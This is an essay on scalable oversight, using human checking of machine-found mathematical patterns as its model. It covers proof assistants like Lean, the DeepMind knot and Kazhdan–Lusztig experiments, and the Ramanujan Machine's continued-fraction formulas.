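# Human proof of machine-found patterns as a model for overseeing superhuman claims

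## From a pattern found by a machine to a claim people have checked

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Its central question is whether people can still determine if a machine's claims are true when the machine can find what they cannot. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of guiding the training of AI models with limited human supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it by the systems being supervised, ones that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that nobody has documented a leading AI company using such a method in production.

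Mathematics is a good place to test whether people can oversee superhuman claims. Since 2021, mathematicians and some scientists have used machines to find patterns, which people then prove, formalize or reject. They are judging claims that none of them had thought of. Whether this approach could also be used to oversee systems far beyond human ability depends on how much of the judging people can still do, and how much effort it takes.

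People can check what a machine finds because of the verification gap, the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 1,000,036,000,099 could try the primes in order, and would fail 78,498 times before reaching 1,000,003, which works. Someone who gets the pair 1,000,003 and 1,000,033 from a machine needs only one multiplication, which takes a few minutes with a pencil. The pair is a certificate, an object that lets others confirm a claim without relying on its author, so it does not matter how the machine found it or whether anyone has reason to trust the machine.

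Many claims come with no such certificate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a paper on supervising the training of powerful models, cites results in complexity theory showing that no efficient check exists for arbitrary computations that consult an "oracle", a black box that returns answers without reasons. A judgment that a plan is wise is probably more like an oracle's answer than like the multiplication. Mathematical proofs are easier to check because every step has to follow from written rules.

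### Six steps, with the primes as an example

The full route has six steps: collecting data, finding a regularity, stating a precise conjecture, proving it, checking the proof, and understanding why the result holds. The prime number theorem went through all six slowly, with a person rather than a machine finding the pattern. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the theorem's beginnings in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026). Carl Friedrich Gauss computed roughly the first 100,000 primes, hoping for a pattern, and found a statistical one. The density of primes falls in inverse proportion to the natural logarithm of the numbers around them.

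Turning that observation into a conjecture, a precise statement that people believe on evidence but have not yet proved, required defining "about" in the claim that the number of primes up to *x* is about *x*/ln *x*. For *x* equal to one million, the formula gives roughly 72,400, which is 8 percent below the true count of 78,498. At one billion it is 5 percent too low. The conjecture is therefore that the ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 as *x* grows without limit, which no table of primes can prove, however long it is.

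Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each found a proof in 1896, about a century after Gauss made his tables. Other mathematicians read and accepted the proofs. In 2004, Jeremy Avigad and colleagues completed a computer check, in which a program verifies every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* recounts how young researchers at a workshop in New York in June 2025 worked eight hours a day for five days to finish another check in Lean, a newer program. Over the same period, number theorists came to treat the primes as if they were scattered at random with a known density, and they have since used that picture to guide many further conjectures.

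Tao told Patel that AI has "driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", which leaves people with thousands of candidate theories to test. His example of why testing matters comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler fitted a curve to the distances and orbital periods of six planets and got a law that held. Johann Bode fitted a different formula to the same distances, and it predicted a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers later found Uranus and Ceres at the distances the formula predicted, with Ceres in the gap. But Neptune was far from its predicted distance, and Bode's law turned out to be a numerical fluke. Before Neptune was discovered, nobody could have told from the fit alone which of the two patterns was real.

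### What a proof assistant checks

Checking has its own bottleneck. No mathematician can personally verify every result that new work rests on, so most rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A proof assistant removes some of that reliance. It is a program in which people or machines write each step of a proof in a formal language, and the computer checks it. Mathematicians use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, more than any other. Translating a statement or a proof into such a language is called formalization. A very small example takes two lines:

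```
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 := by
  decide
```

The first line contains the formal statement, the exact sentence that the check will establish. The second contains the proof, which here is one command that starts a small program to work out the sum. The program builds a complete record of the reasoning and sends it to the kernel, the small core of Lean that accepts or rejects each step. If 35 were changed to 36, Lean would report an error.

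Only the kernel needs to be right. The online guide *What is the kernel?* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The procedures that search for a proof can be as complicated as anyone likes, as long as they produce a record in a small, simple language. The kernel checks that record, so a fault in the search wastes time but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Just as people can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, they can use the kernel to check a proof, and so accept one written by an AI system they don't trust.

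Some trust remains necessary. Lean's reference manual groups AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person first writes the statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. The machine supplies its proof in a second file, and comparator tests whether it proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions at every level and no unapproved axioms. In the strictest mode, several independently written kernels must accept the proof. This matters because a kernel can have errors. Lean's release notes of July 2026 describe the repair of one that could have let malicious code pass off any statement as proved.

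No kernel can test whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a neat example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. With the variables renamed, his attempt to state it looks like this:

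```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip does little harm, since the kernel will reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be worse. A machine could prove it in a moment, and the report that "the theorem is checked in Lean" would be accurate but give no evidence for the intended theorem.

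An expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but longer statements are harder to check. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts vet. For a recent machine proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter to the statement, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups. He remarks that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the machine managed to prove it, which is little help to anyone who wants an independent check on the machine.

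### Three places for a person to stand

A person can take part in this process by writing the proof, reading the machine's proof, or reading only the formal statement. These roles require very different amounts of work and protect against different errors.

The safest way to confirm a machine-found pattern is for people to prove it themselves. In 2021, a machine-learning system pointed mathematicians to a relation between two ways of describing knots, and the mathematicians proved a theorem about it. The machine's output was only a hint, and a bad hint would only have wasted their time. But this method can confirm only what people can prove, so a true claim beyond their abilities stays a conjecture. Because people have to find the proof themselves, they also don't benefit from proofs usually being easier to check than to find.

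Reading the machine's proof is usually easier than finding one, but it still takes an expert, and polished machine prose can make it harder. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show a reader where to slow down. Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI-written proofs can lose this "natural friction", so that routine and hard steps look alike. A formal version alongside the paper does not always help the reader either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying one OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written argument. Checking the Lean code would therefore not have checked the argument a referee would read.

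When a computer checks the proof, people only have to compare the formal statement, and the definitions under it, with what they meant. This works best when the statement was written before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used that statement when a machine proof arrived the following year. If the machine's operator had also supplied the wording, the checkers would have had far more to read. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) already described cases in which programs did almost everything, from proposing a conjecture to proving it and checking the proof. In those cases, the person reading the statement is the only one who asks what the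 machine has shown.

### Stages that run at different speeds

Tao based his essay on a lecture he gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He starts with the crudest goal for mathematicians, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it fails. Taken literally, the goal rewards wrong solutions, so solutions have to be verified after they are generated. A verified proof may still be impossible to follow, so it also needs exposition. A readable proof may still go unused until other mathematicians digest it, which means understanding it, simplifying it and using it in their own research. The last step is what he calls canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks.

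AI tools have sped up generation and, with the help of proof assistants, verification. Their exposition is nearly flawless in grammar but often gives too much space to trivial points and too little to the new idea. Digestion depends on referees and readers who mostly volunteer their time, and Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot speed it up by themselves. Canonicalization is the slowest stage because it needs broad agreement. Results will therefore pile up between the stages, with proofs arriving faster than anyone can verify them and verified proofs arriving faster than anyone can write them up. Tao calls the overall change a passage from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

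The essay makes this case on the assumption that AI tools will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks. In a Mastodon thread, Tao dropped that assumption and described the mismatch as present and growing. Events in November support his description. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had digested them. The first, on whether the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time, had a readable paper and a Lean proof. The second, on the same question for fluids with friction, had a Lean proof and a paper that made its strategy clear but still needed proper writing. The third, on the Riemann hypothesis, existed only as Lean code.

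It is debatable how far oversight needs the later stages. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on mathematicians' tastes. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so there is no clean way to get answers without explanations. Someone who only wants to know whether one well-stated claim holds can still rely on the kernel's check today and wait years for the explanation. Cohn's point matters when that person has to decide what to ask next or notice that the formal statement missed what mattered. Overseers of an AI system would be in that position most of the time.

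### Counting what people manage to check

Three quantities let us compare cases. One is the success rate, the share of examined machine claims that people accepted as correct, which means little unless we know which claims were counted. If a system produces 100 proofs, and experts accept 20, reject 5 and cannot finish checking the other 75, the success rate can be correctly reported as 80 percent of the proofs that got a verdict or 20 percent of all the proofs.

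The 75 unfinished proofs are stalls, claims that people can neither accept nor reject because they cannot finish checking them. Tao found real examples on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. A substantial number had no expert volunteering to check them, and some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them. A stall is a failure of oversight even when the claim is true, because people then have to act without knowing whether it is.

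Labor per accepted result is the total human checking time, including time spent on wrong claims, divided by the number of claims accepted. If every claim gets a verdict, a little algebra shows what drives it. Let *s* be the success rate, *a* the hours needed to accept a correct claim, and *r* the hours needed to reject a wrong one. Then

labor per accepted result = *a* + *r*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If accepting a result takes 10 hours and rejecting one takes 1 hour, then at a success rate of 50 percent each accepted result takes 11 hours. At 2 percent, each takes 59 hours, 49 of them spent rejecting faulty ones. A proof assistant rejects faulty proofs with almost no human time, which brings *r* close to zero, and it cuts *a* to the time a person needs to read the formal statement.

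Readers can't work out any of these quantities from a list of published successes. Fifteen announced solutions might come from 15 attempts, or from 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 1.5 percent. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that the Erdős problems fit the second case. He said AI successes looked amazing on social media, but systematic sweeps found that a tool solved any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time. Stronger models have since exceeded that rate, but announcements are still biased toward successes. Tao says they tend to leave out the failures, the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature. Papers about correct proofs also seldom mention the time spent checking wrong ones. To get a usable rate, someone has to set the list of problems before the machine starts and then report the result for every one.

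## Two patterns from one 2021 experiment: knots and Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

Machine-found patterns are hard to compare because the machine, the people and the field of mathematics usually all change from one case to the next. A 2021 experiment kept the method and the team the same across two unrelated areas of pure mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to look for patterns in both areas. The fourteen authors worked at the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney. In knot theory, the networks helped the team find a relation, which it then proved. In representation theory, which studies symmetry using linear algebra, they helped it find a formula that passed about three million tests, but the team could not prove it in general. Specialists spent almost five more years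 on the problem behind that formula and settled only special cases. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine proof of the whole problem.

### From a trained network to a conjecture

The method begins with a mathematician's guess that one quantity depends on some others. Davies and colleagues explain it with flat-faced solids, such as cubes and pyramids. If nobody knew what determines how many faces such a solid has, a mathematician could generate many solids and record the number of vertices, edges and faces of each, along with its volume and surface area. A neural network would then learn to predict the number of faces from the other four numbers. If its predictions were better than chance, a relation would probably exist. Leonhard Euler found the relation for these solids in the eighteenth century. The number of faces equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus 2. A cube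 has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 6 faces.

Good predictions don't reveal the relation, because a trained network is a long list of numerical weights that mean little to a reader. The next step is attribution, which covers techniques for finding which inputs the predictions depend on. The team used gradient saliency, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. If a network had learned Euler's formula perfectly, an extra vertex would lower its prediction by 1, an extra edge would raise it by 1, and changing the volume or surface area would have no effect. The mathematician could then drop volume and surface area, train a new network on the two remaining inputs, and look for a simple formula. In real research, mathematicians may repeat this cycle several times before they have a conjecture worth trying to prove.

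Each network needed little computing power, training within several hours on a computer with a single graphics processor. Experts used the networks to find where to look and then formulated the conjectures themselves, whereas the Ramanujan Machine generates formulas in bulk for others to prove.

Davies and colleagues mention two main limits of their method. Researchers must be able to generate a large set of examples, and the pattern must appear in examples small enough to compute. A relation that fails only in much larger cases will therefore fit the data perfectly, as one did in the knot case.

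### Knots: the first inequality was false

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the string without cutting it. The signature is an algebraic invariant, a whole number computed from the linking of loops that lie on a surface bounded by the knot. Half its absolute value is a lower limit on how many times the string must pass through itself before the knot comes undone. The trefoil, the simplest knot, has a signature of 2 or −2, depending on which mirror image one takes, so untying it takes at least one pass.

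Other invariants come from geometry. For nearly all the knots in standard tables, the space around the string has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these knots allows only one such geometry, so the volume of the space and the lengths of loops in it are also invariants. Algebraic and geometric invariants belong to very different parts of mathematics, but the team suspected an undiscovered link between them. They trained a network to predict the signature from a large set of geometric invariants, and it detected a pattern.

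Attribution singled out three numbers that describe the region right next to the string. In hyperbolic geometry, the surface of a thin tube around the string can be flat, so it can be cut open and laid out as a parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop that goes once around the string, and the other is the longitude, a loop that runs once along it. The three numbers give the lengths of these two sides and the angle between them, expressed as complex numbers μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude. When the team trained a second network on these three numbers alone, it was about as accurate as the first.

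The mathematicians then looked for a single quantity that would make the pattern simple. They found the natural slope,

slope(*K*) = Re(*λ*/*μ*),

where *K* is the knot and Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram leans. Someone who starts on the meridian and walks away from it at a right angle will eventually come back to it, having travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the slope, and it need not be a whole number. If *μ* = 1 and *λ* = 5 + 3*i*, for example, the slope is 5. For the figure-eight knot the parallelogram is a rectangle, so the slope is 0, and the signature is 0 as well.

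In the data, the slope was close to twice the signature, which mathematicians write as *σ*. The team conjectured that two constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂.

The inequality lets the gap between slope and signature grow only in proportion to the volume. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported it, but the team itself disproved it by constructing counterexamples from braids of a specific form.

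Repeated twisting can make an inequality of this kind fail. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and we add full twists to the bundle. Each full twist changes the signature by 4 on average, and so 2*σ* by 8, but changes the slope by about 9. The gap between 2*σ* and the slope therefore grows by roughly 1 with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists we add, so for any choice of constants, enough twists will push the gap past the right-hand side. If that side never rises above 1,000, a little over 1,000 twists are enough, but such a knot has more than 6,000 crossings. A dataset of ordinary knots is unlikely to contain one.

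The corrected theorem has an extra factor. It states that a constant *c* exists such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³.

Here inj(*K*) is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot shrink to a point. Heavy twisting creates such a loop around the bundle, so the new factor grows where the old inequality failed. If *c* is 0.3 and the volume is 10, the theorem limits the gap to 24 when the injectivity radius is 0.5, but only to 3,000 when the radius is 0.1, which is too loose to be very informative. Davies and colleagues reported that the radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, and they also proved a version that replaces this factor with information about the short loops themselves.

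So people proved less than the data had suggested. They also left the size of *c* open. The team's datasets show that it must be at least 0.23392, and the team thought it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3. Still, the theorem is one of the first to connect the algebraic and geometric invariants of knots, and it bears on other questions, such as which surfaces in four-dimensional space can have a given knot as their boundary.

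The episode is a good argument for having people prove what a machine finds instead of accepting it after enough tests. More data of the same kind would probably have made the false inequality seem more likely to be true. Refuting it took mathematicians who knew how to build extreme knots. They could construct a counterexample, whereas astronomers couldn't see that Bode's law was a fluke until Neptune was discovered.

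How much labor this took is unclear. The article's main text gives the networks' training time but not the mathematicians' hours, and the full proof fills a separate paper. Labor per accepted result would also have to include the time spent on the false inequality and the braids that refuted it. The article does show that proving the theorem took specialists, some of whom had been part of the project from the start. The people who had to judge the machine's hint already knew the field as well as almost anyone.

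### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials: a formula that kept passing tests

The other half of the experiment started from a problem, already famous among specialists, about the polynomials that David Kazhdan and George Lusztig introduced in 1979. Each polynomial belongs to a pair of permutations, or more generally to a pair of elements of a Coxeter group, a kind of group built from reflections. The polynomials govern how the basic building blocks of several important theories of symmetry fit together. They are defined precisely by a complicated recurrence, but the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* notes that how their properties follow from it has remained obscure. Mathematicians conjectured in 1979 that no coefficient is negative. Ben Elias and Geordie Williamson proved this in 2014, and Williamson later co-wrote the 2021 article.

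The conjecture the team worked on concerns diagrams of permutations. Start with 1234 and swap two entries that stand in increasing order, which might give 2134 or 1324. Keep swapping in the same way, and each step leads upward in what mathematicians call the Bruhat order. An interval consists of everything that lies between a bottom permutation and a top one, with an arrow for each upward swap. Between 1234 and 2341 there are eight permutations, counting both ends:

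| Steps up from the bottom | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1234 |
| 1 | 2134, 1324, 1243 |
| 2 | 2314, 2143, 1342 |
| 3 | 2341 |

Twelve arrows connect them, arranged like the edges of a cube, and the polynomial for this pair is 1. Between 1234 and 3412 there are 14 permutations, and the polynomial for that pair is 1 + *q*.

In the 1980s Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that an interval's diagram still determines its polynomial when the permutations are erased and only the dots and arrows remain. Under this combinatorial invariance conjecture, two intervals with the same diagram have the same polynomial, even if one consists of permutations of four objects and the other of permutations of a hundred. *Some open problems on Coxeter groups and unimodality* (2024) calls it the most outstanding open problem about these polynomials, and adds that Kazhdan never conjectured it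 but said in conversation that he believed it. The conjecture doesn't include a rule for getting the polynomial from the diagram. Finding one by eye is close to hopeless because the interesting diagrams are very large. An interval of permutations of nine objects can have 362,880 dots.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the bare diagram, with reasonably high accuracy. It did much better when they gave it only a part of the diagram that earlier research had suggested. They then used attribution to find the parts of each diagram that most influenced the prediction, and checked which swaps the arrows in those parts stood for. Swaps involving the first or last object appeared more often than expected, and swaps of neighboring objects less often. The result held when they retrained the model ten times and compared it with random samples. This was odd, because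 the network had no information about which swap each arrow stood for, and nobody can recover this from the bare diagram.

Thinking about those first-and-last swaps led the mathematicians to a way of splitting an interval into two parts. One is a hypercube, a network of corners and edges like that of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The other is an interval of permutations with one object fewer. The team found a formula that computes the polynomial from these two parts and proved that it works for splits along the first-and-last swaps.

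That theorem does not settle the conjecture, because the splitting requires knowing which arrows are the first-and-last swaps, and the bare diagram doesn't label them. But many diagrams can also be split into a hypercube and a remainder in other ways that can be found without labels. The team tested these splittings on all of the roughly 3 million intervals for permutations of up to seven objects, and on more than 130,000 different diagrams sampled from permutations of eight and nine objects. The formula gave the right polynomial every time, so they conjectured that it works for every such splitting. If they are right, combinatorial invariance follows for permutations, because someone with only a bare diagram could find any valid splitting and use the formula to get the polynomial. The theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

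When the article appeared, the team had proved two statements, refuted one and left one open. Two of the three settled statements were therefore true, but this count includes only statements the team chose to publish. The main text doesn't report how many other pairs of quantities they tried without finding a pattern.

### Almost five years of partial proofs

Specialists had already proved some cases of combinatorial invariance before neural networks were applied to it. They had proved it for lower intervals, which start from the permutation with everything in order, such as 1234. They had also proved it for intervals of length at most 4, where the length is the number of out-of-order pairs in the top permutation minus the number in the bottom one. In May 2021, a few months before the DeepMind article, *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for Ã₂* proved it for the first infinite group in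 which the polynomials are not all trivial.

Progress on the new formula was slow. Three years after the article, Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved it for lower intervals in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*. Invariance was already known for these intervals, so the proof contributed evidence for the formula and a new method of argument. Earlier that year, they had shown in *On combinatorial invariance of parabolic Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* that invariance is equivalent to two variants of it for related polynomials. This gave mathematicians other ways to approach the problem and yielded several new cases of the variants.

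The hypercubes also led to more conjectures. In *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, Esposito and Marietti (2024) defined a more restricted type, the "amazing" hypercube decomposition, and stated a conjecture about it that would also imply invariance. Work on hypercubes in the Bruhat order also proved useful beyond this problem. *A massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat order found by AI* describes a later discovery of very large hypercubes, which involve a class of permutations that statisticians and financial mathematicians already used to spread sample points evenly over a square.

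In January 2026, Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved part of the conjecture for all Coxeter groups in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, showing that the diagram determines the coefficient of *q*. The constant term of a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial is always 1, so this is the first coefficient that can vary. The polynomial's degree is always less than half the length of the interval, so the coefficient of *q* is the only one that can vary up to length 4, and lengths 5 and 6 add at most the coefficient of *q*². They settled the conjecture for every interval of length at most 6. That covers all permutations of four objects, but intervals of permutations of nine objects can have lengths up to 36.

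By concentrating on permutations, other specialists extended the known range there to length 12 during 2026. There was also progress with an older idea, the special matching. A matching pairs each element of an interval with one directly above or below it, and a special matching does so while respecting the order. Special matchings let people compute the polynomial step by step from smaller intervals. In June, *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (2026) proved that this works for permutations whenever an interval has a special matching, but described the main problem as "widely open". One obstacle is that some intervals have no special matching.

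Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, tried to get around this by rebuilding a larger interval that does have one. Their algorithm handles, among others, every interval whose bottom permutation has at most one pair out of order. After decades of work on this approach, that was a small step beyond the classic solved case of lower intervals, whose bottom permutation has no pairs out of order.

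They had a preliminary version of the paper when OpenAI released its proof of the full conjecture, one of hundreds of results produced by an unreleased internal model. Caselli and Marietti cautiously wrote that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture, and that they considered their own approach interesting "regardless of the eventual status" of that proof. In November, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) also used the verb "claim" in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*. *PatternMiner* (2026), a paper on automating the train-and-interpret method with language models, referred to OpenAI's "resolution of the entire conjecture". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists the proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". People have to check such a result by reading the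 manuscript, and few can do that as well as the specialists who were still describing this one as a claim.

The proof also leaves open some of the conjectures that people had built around the problem. The 2021 formula implies invariance, but a diagram could determine its polynomial even if some hypercube splittings gave the wrong answer. A proof of invariance therefore does not show whether the machine-found pattern of 2021 holds in general.

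Esposito and colleagues are working on another stronger conjecture about paths through a diagram, and they report that it is still unsettled. In the cube-shaped example, six shortest paths run from 1234 to 2341. Changing one intermediate permutation turns a path into another, and these changes, called flips, link all six into a ring. In larger intervals, the paths fall into several separate classes. The conjecture is that two classes with the same structure always have the same number of "increasing" paths, on which the swaps follow a fixed order. Esposito and colleagues proved a simple test for whether a class has exactly one increasing path. Like the slope inequality, the conjecture needed a restriction. It covers only Weyl groups, a family that includes the permutations, because it is false for some other reflection groups, such as the symmetries of an icosahedron.

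Their paper also shows how the division of labor has changed since 2021, when the network could only be used to identify which parts of a diagram to look at. Five years later, two commercial AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, worked in parallel and suggested one of the paper's theorems together with its proof, so specialists in the same small field could spend their time checking a complete argument. The models also suggested the formula behind another result without proving it, and the authors proved it with help from a sketch the models had made for a weaker claim. Caselli and Marietti, by contrast, report that they developed their results without any AI.

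### Why the knot pattern yielded first

The two patterns required different kinds of proof. The knot theorem is an inequality with an unspecified constant. When the first version failed, the team could weaken it with an extra factor and still have something new and useful. The hypercube formula is an exact equation with no obvious way to loosen it. A nearly correct formula would not prove invariance, which requires the same polynomial every time. Specialists could narrow the problem only by restricting it to certain intervals or to a single coefficient, and they did both.

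The available tools mattered as well. The team proved the version of the polynomial formula with labels, in which they could work directly with the permutations that define the polynomials. They could not prove the version without labels, where all of that information is gone. *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* describes computing the polynomials from the diagram alone as a major challenge. Since the method, team and formula were the same in both cases, the lack of a tool for this computation is probably a large part of why the team proved only the labeled version.

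A shortage of specialists is a weaker explanation. The community is small, and Barkley, Gaetz, Esposito and Marietti recur throughout the literature. But Esposito and colleagues cite 24 earlier works on the invariance conjecture, while the natural slope had no literature before 2021 because nobody had defined it. If attention mattered most, the conjecture about the polynomials should have been proved first.

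The age of the question probably matters more. Nobody had tried and failed to prove a link between slope and signature, and Davies and colleagues were surprised that researchers in such a well-studied area had overlooked it. Mathematicians had already tried for some 40 years to prove the invariance conjecture, without success. A good hint may be most of what experts need to answer a new question, but with an old one they still have to overcome whatever stopped earlier attempts. Two cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from the others.

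During the long stall, tests were the only basis for relying on the hypercube formula, and the knot inequality had passed its tests too. The formula's record was better, since the team had checked every interval for permutations of up to seven objects rather than just a sample. But small cases can still mislead. The *PatternMiner* project studied length 13, the first length then open for permutations. It showed that any failure of invariance there would have to involve an interval of permutations of 12 objects, with a *q*⁶ coefficient of at least 126. There are 479,001,600 permutations of 12 objects, and the 2021 tests had stopped at nine objects.

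## The Ramanujan Machine and its unproved formulas

Since 2019, programs from the Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, have searched for new formulas for famous constants such as π, *e* (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) and Catalan's constant (about 0.916, the sum 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …). The programs only compare digits, so people have to find out which formulas are true and why. The project built up a backlog of many separate formulas, most of them much easier to prove than the hypercube formula, a single deep claim that specialists could not prove for years.

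Most of the formulas are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. One of the first was

*e* = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Anyone can test it by cutting the fraction off early. Stopping at the 4 gives 3 − 1/4 = 2.75, and stopping at the 5 gives 3 − 1/(4 − 2/5), or about 2.7222.

| Last whole number kept | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/1 | 3 |
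| 4 | 11/4 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 49/18 | 2.722222 |
| 6 | 261/96 | 2.718750 |
| 7 | 1631/600 | 2.718333 |
| 8 | 11743/4320 | 2.718287 |

The true value is 2.718282. Each row follows from the two above it. For example, 1631 is 7 × 261 − 4 × 49, and 600 is 7 × 96 − 4 × 18.

### Searching from both ends

*The Ramanujan Machine* (Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2019) calls its main search method "meet in the middle". The method compares a list of continued fractions whose entries follow simple polynomials, such as *n* + 3 and −*n* in the example, with a list of simple expressions in the target constant, such as *e*/(*e* − 2). The program computes every value on one list to about 10 digits and stores it in a hash table. It then looks up each value from the other list in the table, which it can do without scanning every entry.

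With a million entries on each side, this takes about two million calculations instead of a trillion comparisons. Many matches are coincidences, so the program recalculates both sides to more digits and discards the matches that no longer agree.

### What matching digits can establish

Comparing more digits quickly makes accidental matches rarer. If the values are scattered at random, a search that compares *N* pairs to *d* digits should produce roughly *N* × 10⁻ᵈ accidental matches. For a trillion pairs, that is about 100 matches at 10 digits and 10⁻³⁸ at 50. Raayoni and colleagues make a similar estimate for a billion candidates and put the probability of an accidental match below 10⁻⁴⁰. They tested their formulas to as many as 2,000 digits.

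This is very strong evidence, but the estimate assumes that near misses happen only by chance, and some have a mathematical cause. For example, the integral of cos(2*x*) times the infinite product of cos(*x*), cos(*x*/2), cos(*x*/3) and so on agrees with π/8 for 41 decimal places and differs at the 42nd. By the random estimate, even a search of a billion formulas would have only about a 10⁻³² chance of finding such a match. The match occurs because the integral is the first and by far the largest term of a series that adds up to exactly π/8.

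A proof removes this doubt, and for the *e* formula it is short. Zhentao Lu posted one within weeks of the project's first paper. After a little algebra, it shows that cutting the fraction off *n* steps after the 3 gives exactly

1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(*n* + 1)! + 1/((*n* + 1) × (*n* + 1)!).

With *n* = 1 this is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.75, as in the table. As *n* grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the others form the standard series for *e*, so the machine had found a known series in a different form.

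### Which formulas people proved

Outsiders proved all the formulas in the original manuscript within a few months. The team then extended the search to other constants, including ζ(3), or Apéry's constant, which is the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … and equals about 1.202. Raayoni and colleagues' version of May 2020 lists a sample of 54 formulas and labels each one:

| Constant | Listed | Already known | New and proved | New and unproved |
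|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 15 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| π | 17 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| π², ζ(3) and Catalan's constant | 22 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

Ten months after the first paper, people had proved 24 of the 43 new formulas, or 56 percent. The share proved depended almost entirely on the constant. A continued fraction due to Gauss was enough to prove all the results for π, but the team knew of no similar technique for the constants in the last row.

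Those formulas remained open much longer. The Ramanujan Machine results page, whose latest dated entry is from June 2022, lists about a dozen formulas for π² and a couple of dozen for Catalan's constant, most of them as unproved. It also lists as unproved all the formulas from June 2022 that combine several values of the zeta function.

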